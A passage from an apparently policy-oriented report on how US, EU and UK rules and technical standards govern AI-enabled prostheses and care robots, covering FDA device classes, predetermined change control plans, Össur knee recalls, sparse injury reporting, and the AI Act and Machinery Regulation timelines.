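Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, propose a separate approach in which what a machine may do depends not only on good test results but also on whether people could recover from its likely failures. Liu and Liu ask whether someone or something would detect a failure, whether the failure could be interrupted, whether its effects could be reversed or treated, and whether the harm would be limited. Under their approach, if the answers aren't good enough, the hospital should restrict the machine,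 have it redesigned or refuse to use it.

This approach makes sense when nobody can run enough tests to rule out a rare error. A robot whose worst error is dropping a towel can meet all four conditions with little evidence. A robot that lifts patients might meet the conditions only if it keeps patients within a few centimetres of the mattress, has a brake that works without power, and has a carer beside it. Liu and Liu acknowledge that their approach still needs testing in practice. The protections need testing too. Even if the brake worked in 300 out of 300 trials, there could still be up to a 1 per cent chance that it fails when the robot is holding someone.

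## What does the United States require before and after sale?

In the United States, a company can usually sell a powered prosthetic knee without first showing a regulator any test results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, but whether it reviews a device before sale also depends on a long list of exemptions.

### Three classes

Every maker has to follow the FDA's general controls, such as registering with the agency, labelling products truthfully and reporting serious injuries. Class I devices face only these controls. For Class II, the FDA can add special controls for one type of device, such as particular tests or warnings. Class III is for the devices with the highest risk. *Premarket approval*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires their makers to get approval before sale by providing evidence that the device is safe and effective.

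The maker of a Class II device must submit a premarket notification, or 510(k), unless the device is exempt. The maker has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. A new type of device has no predicate, so it starts in Class III even if its risks are low. Its maker can file a De Novo request asking the FDA to move it to Class I or II.

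### Where artificial limbs fall

| Device | Class | FDA review before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Component, such as a powered hand | I | None |
| Assembled leg, such as a knee, shin, ankle and foot | II | None |
| Arm with a powered elbow or shoulder and more than two movements powered at once | II, with special controls | 510(k) |

The categories for components and assembled legs date from 1983. eCFR's current *External limb prosthetic component* exempts components from 510(k) review and most of the FDA's quality-system rules, but makers must still keep records and complaint files. The FDA's quality rules therefore don't require the maker of a powered hand to do a hazard analysis like MammoBot's, though a careful company would do one anyway.

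Under the rule reproduced by PocketLaw, assembled legs are in Class II but are also exempt from 510(k) review. The boundary between a component and an assembled leg is unclear. FDA recall records list Össur's Rheo Knee, a microprocessor knee, under the code for assembled legs but describe it as a "lower limb prosthetic component". The distinction affects which quality rules apply, but neither type of device needs review before sale.

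Powered arms are different because of one product, the DEKA Arm System. It had no predicate, so its maker filed a De Novo request, which the FDA took 693 days to decide, according to Innolitics' *DEKA ARM SYSTEM*. The evidence included a study of 36 people at four sites. Today's Medical Developments reports that about 90 per cent of them could do things with the arm that they couldn't do with their usual prosthesis, such as using keys. The study is good evidence of benefit but weak evidence on rare errors, because even if none of the 36 had a dangerous error, the arm could still be unsafe for up to 8 per cent of wearers.

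The FDA granted the request in May 2014, and FDA (2016) added the new category to the regulations. It covers arms with more than two powered degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) that can work at the same time, including at least one at the elbow or shoulder. Makers can't avoid the category by selling the parts separately, because LegalFix's text of the rule treats parts that work as a system as one arm.

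Any later maker of such an arm has to file a 510(k) and meet the special controls:

- tests of electrical, thermal and mechanical safety, and of the battery and any wireless link
- software verification and validation, with a hazard analysis
- bench tests and simulated use, including tests of durability
- evidence that materials touching the wearer are safe for the body
- clinical experience and tests of how people use the arm
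- labelling for the prosthetist and the wearer

The labelling must explain how to fit and program the arm and describe all its modes and safety features. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Upper extremity prosthesis including a simultaneously powered elbow and/or shoulder* also requires the labelling to identify the patients for whom the arm has proved effective and summarise the testing in detail.

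### Joints count, learning doesn't

These categories depend on a limb's mechanical structure, not on how much of its controller is learned. A powered hand that uses a neural network to choose grips can still be a Class I component that needs no review. An arm with a powered elbow, wrist and hand needs a review and clinical evidence even if engineers wrote every rule in its software. Replacing the Power Knee's finite state machine with a network like Shim and colleagues' wouldn't automatically move the knee to another class.

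Makers have described prosthetic knees as intelligent for years. An earlier recall record, ICIJ's *Device Recall Rheo Knee*, describes the knee as using "Artificial Intelligence to continuously adapt" to its wearer. The record doesn't explain the phrase, which could cover anything from a neural network to a few self-adjusting rules.

Mechanical structure is a rough guide to how dangerous a powered arm is, because a powered elbow can drive a hand into the wearer's face, which a powered hand can't do on its own. It is a poor guide for legs. A commercial version of the research leg described earlier, with its 180-newton-metre knee and ankle, would fall under an exempt category unless the FDA decided that it was too different from existing legs.

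The FDA has considered another way to sort devices, but only for those that use generative AI. In August, it published a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess their risks (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's idea of considering both how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A prosthetic leg that selects its own stair settings would rank high on both measures, while a robot that delivers towels would rank high on independence but low on harm.

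This approach would suit prostheses better than counting joints, but the paper wouldn't change their classes. Most intent classifiers don't use generative AI, so the paper wouldn't cover them. By November the FDA had received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### How far does an exemption stretch?

Under 21 C.F.R. § 890.9, a device in an exempt category is exempt from 510(k) only if its characteristics already exist in products of that type on the market or are "reasonably foreseeable". The maker still has to file a 510(k) if the device has a different intended use from those products or works by a different fundamental scientific technology. The regulation's example of a different technology is a surgical instrument that cuts with a laser instead of a blade.

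A maker and the FDA could disagree about whether a learned controller counts as a different technology. The maker could argue that the leg has the same motor, sensors and battery, and that only the control software has changed. Powered knees and adaptive software are already on the market, which makes further adaptation foreseeable. The FDA could argue that a network trained on other people's steps can fail in ways that a hand-written controller can't, and that reviewers need different evidence to judge it.

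The maker's argument seems stronger for a classifier that chooses among hand-written modes than for a network that sets the torque directly, because even a wrong choice of mode produces settings that an engineer has checked. However, the maker is the first to judge whether the argument holds. A maker can ask the FDA how it would classify a device, but one that is confident of its exemption can start selling without asking, and the FDA may not examine the question until something goes wrong.

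The exemption may also widen over time. Once one company sells a leg with a learned controller, the next company can cite the controller as a characteristic already on the market, even if nobody has reviewed either leg.

### When is a care robot a medical device?

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The FDA infers this intended use from evidence such as labels and advertisements, so two identical robots can have different legal status.

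| Job | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Fetching towels or specimens | Not a medical device |
| Feeding someone who can't eat unaided | Medical device if sold for that purpose, possibly exempt |
| Lifting a patient | Medical device, possibly exempt |
| Examining a patient | Medical device, usually with a review |

A robot like Moxi that carries supplies around a hospital is a delivery machine, so workplace safety law covers the risk that it knocks somebody over, as it would for a motorised trolley.

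Feeding robots are harder to classify. *21 C.F.R. Subpart F* has an exempt Class I category for daily activity assist devices, which includes eating, dressing, grooming and transfer aids. A feeding robot may not fit this category, even if its maker calls it an eating aid, because the rule defines these aids as a "modified adaptor or utensil". That suggests a spoon with a thick handle more than a motorised arm that moves a fork towards someone's face. The limits on the exemption in section 890.9 also apply, and a robot arm seems likely to count as a different technology.

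The FDA also classifies patient lifts by their hardware. Mains-powered lifts are in Class II (section 880.5500 of its regulations) and battery-powered ones are in Class I (section 880.5510). Both types are exempt from 510(k) review, within similar limits. A mobile robot runs on a battery, so it would be in Class I if it counted as a patient lift. But these categories suit a sling hoist operated by a carer, and the maker of a robot that decides for itself where to put its arms under a patient would have trouble defending the exemption.

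Robots that examine patients are the clearest case of medical devices because the legal definition includes diagnosis. A robot that holds an ultrasound probe for a distant sonographer is a medical device even if it makes no decisions.

One robot can do several of these jobs. For PAQUITOP, the robot for transfusion wards, carrying a bag of blood is transport, but matching the bag to a patient or measuring vital signs has a medical purpose. The FDA can treat each function of a product separately, but software that isn't a medical device can still harm a patient, for example if the transport software drives the robot into a drip stand.

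Household robots are the largest gap. A robot sold for chores is usually a consumer product, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't approve before sale. If the robot runs on a general-purpose model, its owner can ask it to help a frail parent out of a chair, and it may try. The maker can label it as unsuitable for care, but relatives can still ask it to help. The robot's software could refuse such requests, though language models don't refuse reliably. An advertisement showing the robot lifting a grandparent would be much stronger evidence of a medical purpose than an owner's decision to use it that way.

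### Approving changes in advance

The maker of a device that has been through FDA review must normally go back to the agency before making a change that could significantly affect safety. Retraining a classifier, which a company might want to do every few months, could be such a change. The company can choose to submit a predetermined change control plan, which lets the FDA approve a set of future changes along with the device. Congress added these plans to the U.S. Code in 2022.

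FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) describes the three parts of a plan. The description of modifications lists the changes. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

Suppose a company sells a powered arm that comes under the 2016 order. Eight electrodes record the wearer's muscle signals, and an intent classifier chooses among ten movements of the elbow, wrist and hand. The company's plan might look like this (all the figures are made up):

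| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the classifier up to twice a year on new recordings from adult wearers, with the same electrodes and the same ten movements |
| Protocol: data | Train on at least 200 wearers, and test on 60 others from clinics that supplied no training data |
| Protocol: recorded tests | The error rate must be no more than 1 percentage point above that of the version the FDA cleared |
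| Protocol: live tests | The 60 test wearers use the arm for five hours each, with no unintended elbow movement |
| Protocol: release | Install the update at the clinic, tell the wearer what has changed and keep the old version available |
| Impact assessment | The main risk is that the elbow moves while the wearer is holding a hot drink. A fixed speed limit, which the plan can't change, reduces the harm |

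Using separate clinics follows the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the training data. Otherwise, a classifier could score well because it has learned how one clinic places its electrodes.

If the retrained classifier passes every test, the company can release it without a new submission. The company has to document the change, and the FDA recommends updating the labelling with the new performance figures. If the elbow moves unexpectedly even once in the 300 hours, the company can't release the update under the plan.

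If the company also wanted the arm to work for children or perform an eleventh movement, it would probably need a new submission, because the plan covers neither change. The original plan could have included a new source of muscle signals, because FDA staff listed some changes to a model's inputs as suitable. They also listed better performance from retraining, and use in a subgroup of the original patients for whom the maker now has more data.

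The live test provides only limited evidence of safety. At about 95 per cent confidence, the 3/n rule shows that 300 hours without an unintended movement rule out only rates above one per 100 hours. Someone who wears the arm for ten hours a day could still have one every ten days. Even if the new version is safe for all 60 test wearers, it could be unsafe for up to 5 per cent of people.

Repeated attempts would weaken the test further. A classifier that averages one unintended movement per 100 hours has a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 hours without one. If the company tried ten equally bad versions, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10). The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, or count the results of failed versions against the next one.

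### Classifiers that keep learning

Change control plans can also cover software that updates itself, including software that becomes different on each person's device. FDA staff suggested setting clear boundaries for automatic updates and discussing them with the agency early.

This would be difficult for an arm that learns from its wearer at home, because nobody labels the movements or watches for mistakes. The plan could limit how far the classifier may drift from the cleared version, and require that version to be restored if the classifier fails a short test in which the wearer is prompted to make known movements. This test would detect a classifier that had stopped recognising "open", but might miss one that had started to move the elbow when the wearer laughs.

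Plans are also a poor way to introduce machine learning for the first time. Nicholas Petrick, an FDA scientist, warned in the webinar that this would be "a little bit problematic", since the original device's studies may be very different from those an AI model needs. If a prosthetic leg was reviewed with a hand-written controller, its maker would probably need a new submission to replace that controller with a neural network.

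Live tests may also need the FDA's permission before they start, as some studies of risky devices do. Aneesh Deoras, another official, expected that most tests under a plan wouldn't need permission, and that a change risky enough to need it would probably be too significant for a plan. Five hours of ordinary use of a prosthetic arm might qualify as low risk, but walking down stairs on a retrained leg might not, even in a harness.

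### Where the guidance stands in late 2026

The FDA first issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and replaced it in August 2025 with *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The current version applies to AI-enabled devices that go through 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval. In August 2026, RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reported that an international forum of regulators had also published principles for such plans.

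The agency's broader guidance on AI-enabled devices, which covers a device's whole life from design to monitoring in use, is still a draft. FDA announced it in January 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Device Software Functions*. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the "B-list" of documents to publish if resources allowed. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it was now a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

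The final guidance and the draft have little effect on exempt prosthetic limbs, because both cover what a maker should put in a submission and exempt devices don't need one. The statute also provides for change control plans only for approved or cleared devices. A company that makes an exempt prosthetic leg could use the draft as good engineering advice, but the FDA wouldn't check whether it had.

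The maker of an exempt leg can therefore change its software more freely than the maker of a reviewed arm. As long as the leg stays within the exemption, its maker can retrain the controller and release an update without the FDA's agreement. The arm's maker needs either an approved plan or, for a significant change, a new submission.

Prosthetic legs could reasonably stay exempt, because the market is small and a review of almost two years could keep a useful product from reaching anyone. *FDA Product Code PAE* lists the DEKA Arm as the only device ever to enter its category. The cost of review may be part of the reason, but such an arm is also expensive to build and few people need one. One compromise would be to keep the exemption for hand-written controllers and require a short submission for learned ones, with results from live tests and injected faults.

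### Two knees that lost power

The FDA learns about exempt devices mainly from what happens after they are sold. The clearest recent examples are two recalls by Össur. In a recall, a company corrects or removes a product already on the market, often without collecting it.

On March 25, 2024, Össur began a recall of Rheo Knees because of faults in their firmware, the software built into the device. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall RHEO KNEE* (2024), the knees could give unintended warnings and shut down, which could make their wearers fall. The FDA recorded the cause as "Software design". One entry covers a single knee, and FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall RHEO KNEE XC* (2024) covers another 107 units of a related model. ("Class 2" here describes the recall. Recall classes run in the opposite direction to device classes, so the most serious recalls are Class 1.)

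Össur corrected the knees through a remote update. On April 4, it emailed customers instructions to check serial numbers and run a Windows application that installed new firmware. Updating them remotely was probably much faster than returning the knees to Iceland, and wearers could keep their prostheses. But a remote update can also spread a new fault to every knee within days, so it needs the same testing as the original software.

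The Power Knee recall had a mechanical cause. Össur's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2023) warned that a knock to the heel or toe could disrupt the connection between some batteries and the knee. The knee would then briefly lose power and might stop supporting the wearer. A hard landing knocks the heel just before the wearer's weight comes onto the knee. A brake that works without the battery would have made this fault less dangerous.

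The recall covered batteries shipped between January 24 and August 30, 2023. Össur had introduced inspections by August 30 to keep faulty batteries out of new shipments, but its notice to customers is dated November 30. Investigating a fault and producing replacements takes time, but during those three months some wearers may have been using batteries that Össur no longer considered good enough to ship. In the notice, Össur called the risk of a fall "unacceptable" and told customers to replace the batteries.

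The recorded failures were in firmware and a connector, with no mention in either record of a learned component misjudging the wearer's intent. This fits the evidence that powered knees on sale use little machine learning. Even with a perfect intent classifier, a leg would be unsafe if it could switch off while in use.

### Why so few reports?

Manufacturers have to report to the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. Patients and clinicians can report too, but most don't have to. The FDA groups the reports by product code, and the code for external knee, shin, ankle and foot assemblies is ISW.

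FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for ISW shows only nine reports since 2021. They include four falls, two limb fractures and a hip fracture, though a single report can list several injuries. One report describes unintended movement of the device, and three contain too little information to identify the problem.

The page also lists three recalls, all by Össur companies. The one posted in May 2024 is the Rheo Knee recall, and the one posted in January 2024 is probably the Power Knee battery recall. As of July 2026, the page showed no recalls from 2025 or 2026, but there may be recalls of prostheses under other codes, such as the codes for components.

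Nine reports in about five and a half years could mean that these legs are very safe or that most injuries go unreported. Suppose 10,000 people wear legs under this code, each falls once a year, and the leg causes one fall in 100 (made-up figures). The legs would cause 100 falls a year, or about 550 over the whole period, and nine reports would be less than 2 per cent of that total. Many of those falls wouldn't cause a serious injury, but the example shows that there can be a real problem even when few reports are filed.

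A fall appears in the database only if the wearer mentions it, somebody suspects that the leg caused it, and the maker hears about it and judges that it meets the reporting rule. People with above-knee amputations fall often enough that they may blame themselves or a loose rug. If a leg uses its stair settings on level ground for half a second, the wearer may notice only a stumble and have no reason to suspect the software.

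The page also doesn't show how many legs are in use or how many steps people take on them, so the count can't be converted into a rate. The count combines motorised knees with simple mechanical ones, so it can't show whether learned controllers are more or less dangerous than hand-written ones. An absence of reports is even weaker evidence of safety when a device is rare. The FDA page for the DEKA Arm's category shows no reports or recalls, but that category contains only one product.

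Reports can also overstate a device's problems. A report doesn't prove that the device caused the injury, and a recall can prompt people to report problems they would otherwise have ignored.

Powered legs could provide better evidence. They already have the inertial sensors and load cell needed to detect many falls, and they could save the last few seconds of sensor readings before each fall, along with the selected mode and the software version. Combined with a step count, these records would give the rate of falls for each software version. Wearers would have to agree to share the data, and some might reasonably object to a leg that reports where and when they fell. A log without location or time of day would avoid much of that problem and still show whether the leg had chosen the wrong mode.

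## What do Europe, the United Kingdom and international standards require?

European rules classify products by purpose and risk, whereas US rules classify powered arms largely by how many joints have motors. The European classification determines whether an independent organisation, called a notified body, must examine the product before sale. For a machine with learned components, it also helps determine whether the strictest duties in the European Union's AI Act apply.

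Three EU laws are relevant. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers products that diagnose or treat disease or compensate for a disability. The Machinery Regulation covers most products with a motor and moving parts and replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as checking training data, keeping logs and letting people oversee the system.

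Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system in a product is high-risk only if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the listed EU product laws, or be such a product itself. That law must also require a third party to assess the product.

### A powered knee with a learned controller

A powered knee compensates for a disability, so it is a medical device under the EU Medical Device Regulation. The regulation has four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III), and manufacturers have generally put computer-controlled knees in Class I. Software that drives a device is in the same class as the device, so replacing a finite state machine with a neural network doesn't move the knee to a higher class.

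The maker of a Class I device, such as a prosthetic knee, must manage its risks, evaluate the clinical evidence and keep a technical file, which is more than the US requires for an exempt prosthetic component. But the maker itself declares that the knee conforms, and no notified body checks the file before sale. The knee therefore doesn't meet the AI Act's second condition, third-party assessment, so the Act doesn't classify its learned controller as high-risk, even though a wrong torque could make the wearer fall downstairs.

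The risk class of a robotic prosthesis is open to argument. Rule 9 of the MDR puts active therapeutic devices that "administer or exchange energy" in Class IIa, or in IIb if the exchange could be hazardous. A motor that lifts its wearer up a stair arguably does this, and makers of powered exoskeletons have commonly placed them in Class IIa. But powered wheelchairs and patient hoists are usually in Class I, although their motors move the whole body. The comparison with exoskeletons seems stronger for a prosthetic knee that pushes than for a microprocessor knee that only brakes.

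If Rule 9 applied, a notified body would have to assess the knee, which would trigger the AI Act's high-risk duties. Some of these would be useful, such as the duty to check that training data represent the people who will use the knee. Human oversight would be harder, because nobody can review a command every 10 milliseconds. It would probably mean an off switch, a safe state and a clinician who reviews the logs.

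A powered knee also counts as machinery under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), because it is an assembly with a drive system and linked parts, at least one of which moves. Under the MDR, the knee must meet any machinery requirement that is more specific than the MDR's own, but the maker still follows the MDR's assessment procedure.

### A robot that feeds care-home residents

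A feeding robot sold for people whose disabilities stop them from feeding themselves is a medical device. It would probably be in Class I, for the same reasons as a wheelchair, so it wouldn't need a notified body and its software wouldn't be high-risk.

If the company instead sells the same arm as a general service robot that hands out meals and snacks, the Machinery Regulation is the main law, and the need for a notified body depends on a list in its Annex I. Part A of the list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions, as well as machinery with such systems built in. A learned vision system that stops the fork when it is heading for an eye instead of a mouth performs a safety function. If its behaviour also counts as self-evolving, a notified body has to assess it.

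*Draft MEG Meeting Minutes* (2026), from an April meeting of the EU's machinery expert group, confirm that Part A products always need a notified body. The maker of a Part B product can declare conformity itself if it fully applies standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

| Product, as sold | Main law | Category | Notified body? | AI Act high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered knee, usual view | MDR | Class I | No | None |
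| Powered knee, if Rule 9 applies | MDR | Class IIa or IIb | Yes | Directly, from August 2028 |
| Feeding robot for disabled people | MDR | Probably Class I | No | None |
| Service robot with a self-evolving safety function | Machinery Regulation | Annex I, Part A | Yes | Through machinery law, by August 2028 |
| Service robot with conventional safety functions | Machinery Regulation | Usually not on the list | No | None |

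Oddly, a robot sold to feed people who can't push it away may get less outside checking than one sold to hand out biscuits. As in the US, labels and advertising help to show a robot's purpose, so the maker can't simply pick the easier route. But if a robot is near the boundary between medical and non-medical, its maker has a reason to describe it as medical.

The Machinery Regulation may not cover robots for private homes, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot with Wi-Fi that a family buys for chores might qualify for this exclusion, though it seems better suited to a food mixer than to a machine that can lift a person.

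### What is self-evolving behaviour?

Developers can freeze a neural network after training, so that it responds to the same input in the same way until somebody updates it, or they can let it keep learning in use. A network that keeps learning clearly has self-evolving behaviour, but it is less clear whether a frozen one does.

On a narrow reading, a frozen network isn't self-evolving because it doesn't change after sale. On a broad reading, it is, because its behaviour evolved from data during training. The narrow reading fits the words better, but the broad one fits the purpose of Part A, which is partly to address serious risks that existing standards don't cover or existing methods can't assess with confidence. Both problems apply to a frozen network that locates mouths. Under the narrow reading, a company could avoid assessment by a notified body by freezing the network, even if it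 replaced the frozen version every month.

The Commission can also move a category from Part A to Part B as standards and methods improve. If it moved learned safety functions, their makers could assess their own products, provided they applied the standards in full.

The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act define a safety component differently. Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety component is sold separately, and the machine can work without it. A collision detector sold as an add-on qualifies, but a prosthetic knee's main controller doesn't. Under the AI Act, a component can qualify because its purpose is to reduce risk or because its failure would endanger people or property.

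In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act's definition of a safety component to exclude software used only for convenience, user assistance or better performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A feature that suggests dessert would normally fall outside the definition. If it also decided whether a resident who chokes easily could have nuts, its failure could be fatal. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* therefore advises companies to consider a system's realistic failures as well as its stated purpose, and to add guardrails against those failures.

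The Machinery Regulation has three further requirements for machines with self-evolving control systems. The machine must stay within its defined task and space, people must be able to correct it at any time, and it must record data about its safety-related decisions. The maker must keep those data for a year so it can show them to the authorities.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, explain why such records matter. In their example, a forklift's learned braking system fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind boxes, and the driver has no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. A carer whose robot jabbed a resident would have the same problem. The recording rule helps an inspector, but it doesn't give the carer a right to see the data.

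### When does an update make a new machine?

A care robot's software may change many times after delivery, and most updates shouldn't require a fresh assessment. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is a "substantial modification" only if all of these are true:

- The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It calls for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

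Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. This could be a care home that loads new software onto its robot.

The third condition fits learned software badly. Suppose an unplanned update makes the feeding robot worse at finding mouths in dim light. The remedy is probably better training data rather than a guard, so on a literal reading the update isn't substantial, however much it increases the risk to residents.

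The AI Act has a broader test for high-risk systems. A change is substantial if it wasn't planned for in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A system may keep learning without a new assessment if its provider set out the changes in advance, much as in a US change control plan, and they were part of the original assessment.

| Change to a feeding robot | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, if the robot is a high-risk medical device |
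|---|---|---|
| The maker retrains the mouth detector within limits set at the first assessment | Not substantial | Not substantial |
| An unplanned update doubles the arm's speed, so the robot needs a new proximity sensor and changes to its safety controls | Substantial | Substantial if it affects compliance |
| An unplanned update makes the mouth detector worse in dim light | Probably not substantial | Probably substantial |
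| A care home adds software for brushing teeth | Depends on the new protection it needs | Substantial, because the purpose has changed |

The AI Act's rule on substantial modification won't automatically apply to robots sold as machinery. By August 2028 the Commission must add AI requirements on matters such as risk management, data, logs and incident reports to the Machinery Regulation, but the list of requirements it must carry over doesn't include that rule.

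The word "planned" also needs limits. If a company could plan for "regular improvements to the model", almost no update would ever be substantial.

The maker of a Class I prosthetic knee can release a retrained controller without anyone's approval, because the knee has no certificate that an update could invalidate. The maker must still keep the risk file up to date and make sure that the knee conforms. If the knee were in Class IIa or above, a substantial change would normally need the notified body's approval.

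### What changed in 2026

The EU adopted its "Digital Omnibus on AI" in July 2026, mainly because standards and national authorities weren't ready for the AI Act. The main dates are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product law already gives equal protection, so that some AI Act duties can be limited |
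| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for sensitive uses, such as emotion recognition |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under product law to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in products such as medical devices, and the new AI requirements for machinery must apply |

The previous deadline for high-risk AI in products was August 2027, so these makers gained a year. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms that the Act will take full effect in 2028.

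The amendment moved machinery to a part of the AI Act under which almost none of the high-risk duties apply directly. Machinery will instead get equivalent requirements through its own law. The amendment did not move medical devices, so the AI Act's requirements still apply directly to them, according to Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices. One integrated assessment covers both the AI Act and medical device law.

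Ståhl and Romani argue that the move leaves workers who use machines without proper protection for two years. They are partly right. Most of the gap comes from the postponement, which also makes medical devices wait until August 2028, and the Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving systems will apply from January. But if the Commission misses its deadline, the AI Act's duties will apply to high-risk medical devices and not to high-risk AI in machinery.

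In the meantime, makers of machinery can rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani point out that these can't replace a legal duty. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that no harmonised machinery standards deal with AI yet, though the regulation's safety requirements still apply in full.

If a company sells even one unit of a high-risk system before 2 August 2028, the amendment also lets it keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. For example, the maker of a Class IIa powered knee that goes on sale in July 2028 could sell identical knees for years, but retraining the controller might count as a significant change. That gives the maker a reason not to retrain a mediocre controller, even when new data would make it safer.

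Some commentators doubt that the delay solves much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too strict. Morgan Lewis (2026), in *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments*, regrets that medical devices didn't get the same treatment as machinery.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the MDR and change how the AI Act lists medical devices. Device law would then become the main framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee voted on the plan on 3 December 2026 and largely kept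 it. The Council of the EU (2026) reported that the full Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. Until the reform becomes law, the 2028 date and the direct duties still apply.

MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, wants a single route through device law, which would spare companies from proving the same thing twice. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warns that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Both have money at stake, since MedTech Europe's members pay for assessments and TÜV-Verband's members sell them. The reform's effect on safety would depend on whether device law incorporated the substance of the AI Act's duties on data, logs and robustness.

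For prosthetic knees the dispute may make little difference. A Class I knee falls outside the high-risk duties whichever side wins.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older European directives. A powered knee would normally be in Class I there too. Its maker declares that it conforms to the regulations and registers it with the MHRA, without an outside assessment. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules, so the EU's proposed reform would directly affect it. The UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* describes the proposed changes.

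A feeding robot that compensates for a disability would be a medical device in Great Britain as well. If it were sold as a general service robot, the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008 would apply. They are based on the old European directive and have no special category for machine learning, so using a learned system to protect a resident's eyes wouldn't by itself require an outside assessment.

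The MHRA has put more effort into monitoring devices after sale. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had to follow stricter rules on collecting safety data and report most serious incidents within 15 days. Monitoring after sale suits learned components because their rare errors may appear only after many people have used them. As in the US, however, reporting still depends on somebody suspecting that the device played a part in the incident.

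In 2023 the MHRA and the US and Canadian regulators published principles for predetermined change control plans, which cover software updates. The principles are guidance and don't give a British maker a legal right to update software without review.

In 2024 the agency launched the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where companies and regulators work through difficult questions about AI devices together under controlled conditions. A company might test ways to detect that a model is getting worse in use, for example, or to explain its output to a clinician, but taking part doesn't amount to approval.

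The sandbox's first two rounds concentrated on software that handles information, such as tools for reading scans or taking clinical notes. A powered leg would raise different questions, such as how many injected sensor faults it has to survive. No published rule sets that number, so agreeing on one with a company would be a good use of the sandbox for regulators.

### What the standards test

Laws set broad requirements, and technical standards explain how to meet them. Standards are usually voluntary, but a product that meets a harmonised standard is legally presumed to satisfy the requirements that standard covers.

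| Standard and edition | What it covers | What it does about learned components |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 (2019) | How to manage a medical device's risks | Covers their hazards, but has no specific method for them |
| IEC 62304 (2006, amended 2015) | How to develop and maintain medical software | Covers the code, but not the choice of training data |
| IEC 60601-1 (2005, amended 2012 and 2020) | Electric shock, heat, moving parts and single faults in medical electrical equipment | No specific tests |
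| IEC 80601-2-78 (2019) | Rehabilitation robots | No method for judging a trained model |
| ISO 22523 (2006) | Artificial limbs and braces | Silent |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots | Covers wrong autonomous decisions in general terms |

Under **ISO 14971**, the maker identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduces the risk, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keeps collecting information after sale. The maker sets its own limits for acceptable risk, so two companies could both follow the standard even if one accepted a dangerous misstep every 100,000 steps and the other demanded a rate ten times lower. A 2023 guide, BS/AAMI 34971, applies this process to machine learning and covers problems such as biased data and users who trust the software too much.

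**IEC 62304** classifies software by the worst harm it could contribute to. Class A software can't cause injury, Class B could cause a minor injury, and Class C could cause death or serious injury. A leg's controller would normally be in Class C unless something outside the software reduced the risk. Developers of Class C software have to write a detailed design for each unit of code, test each unit and control every change. A neural network's code may be short and fully documented, but its behaviour depends on millions of fitted numbers that nobody designed individually. AMLAS, described earlier, fills much of this gap, but IEC 62304 doesn't require it.

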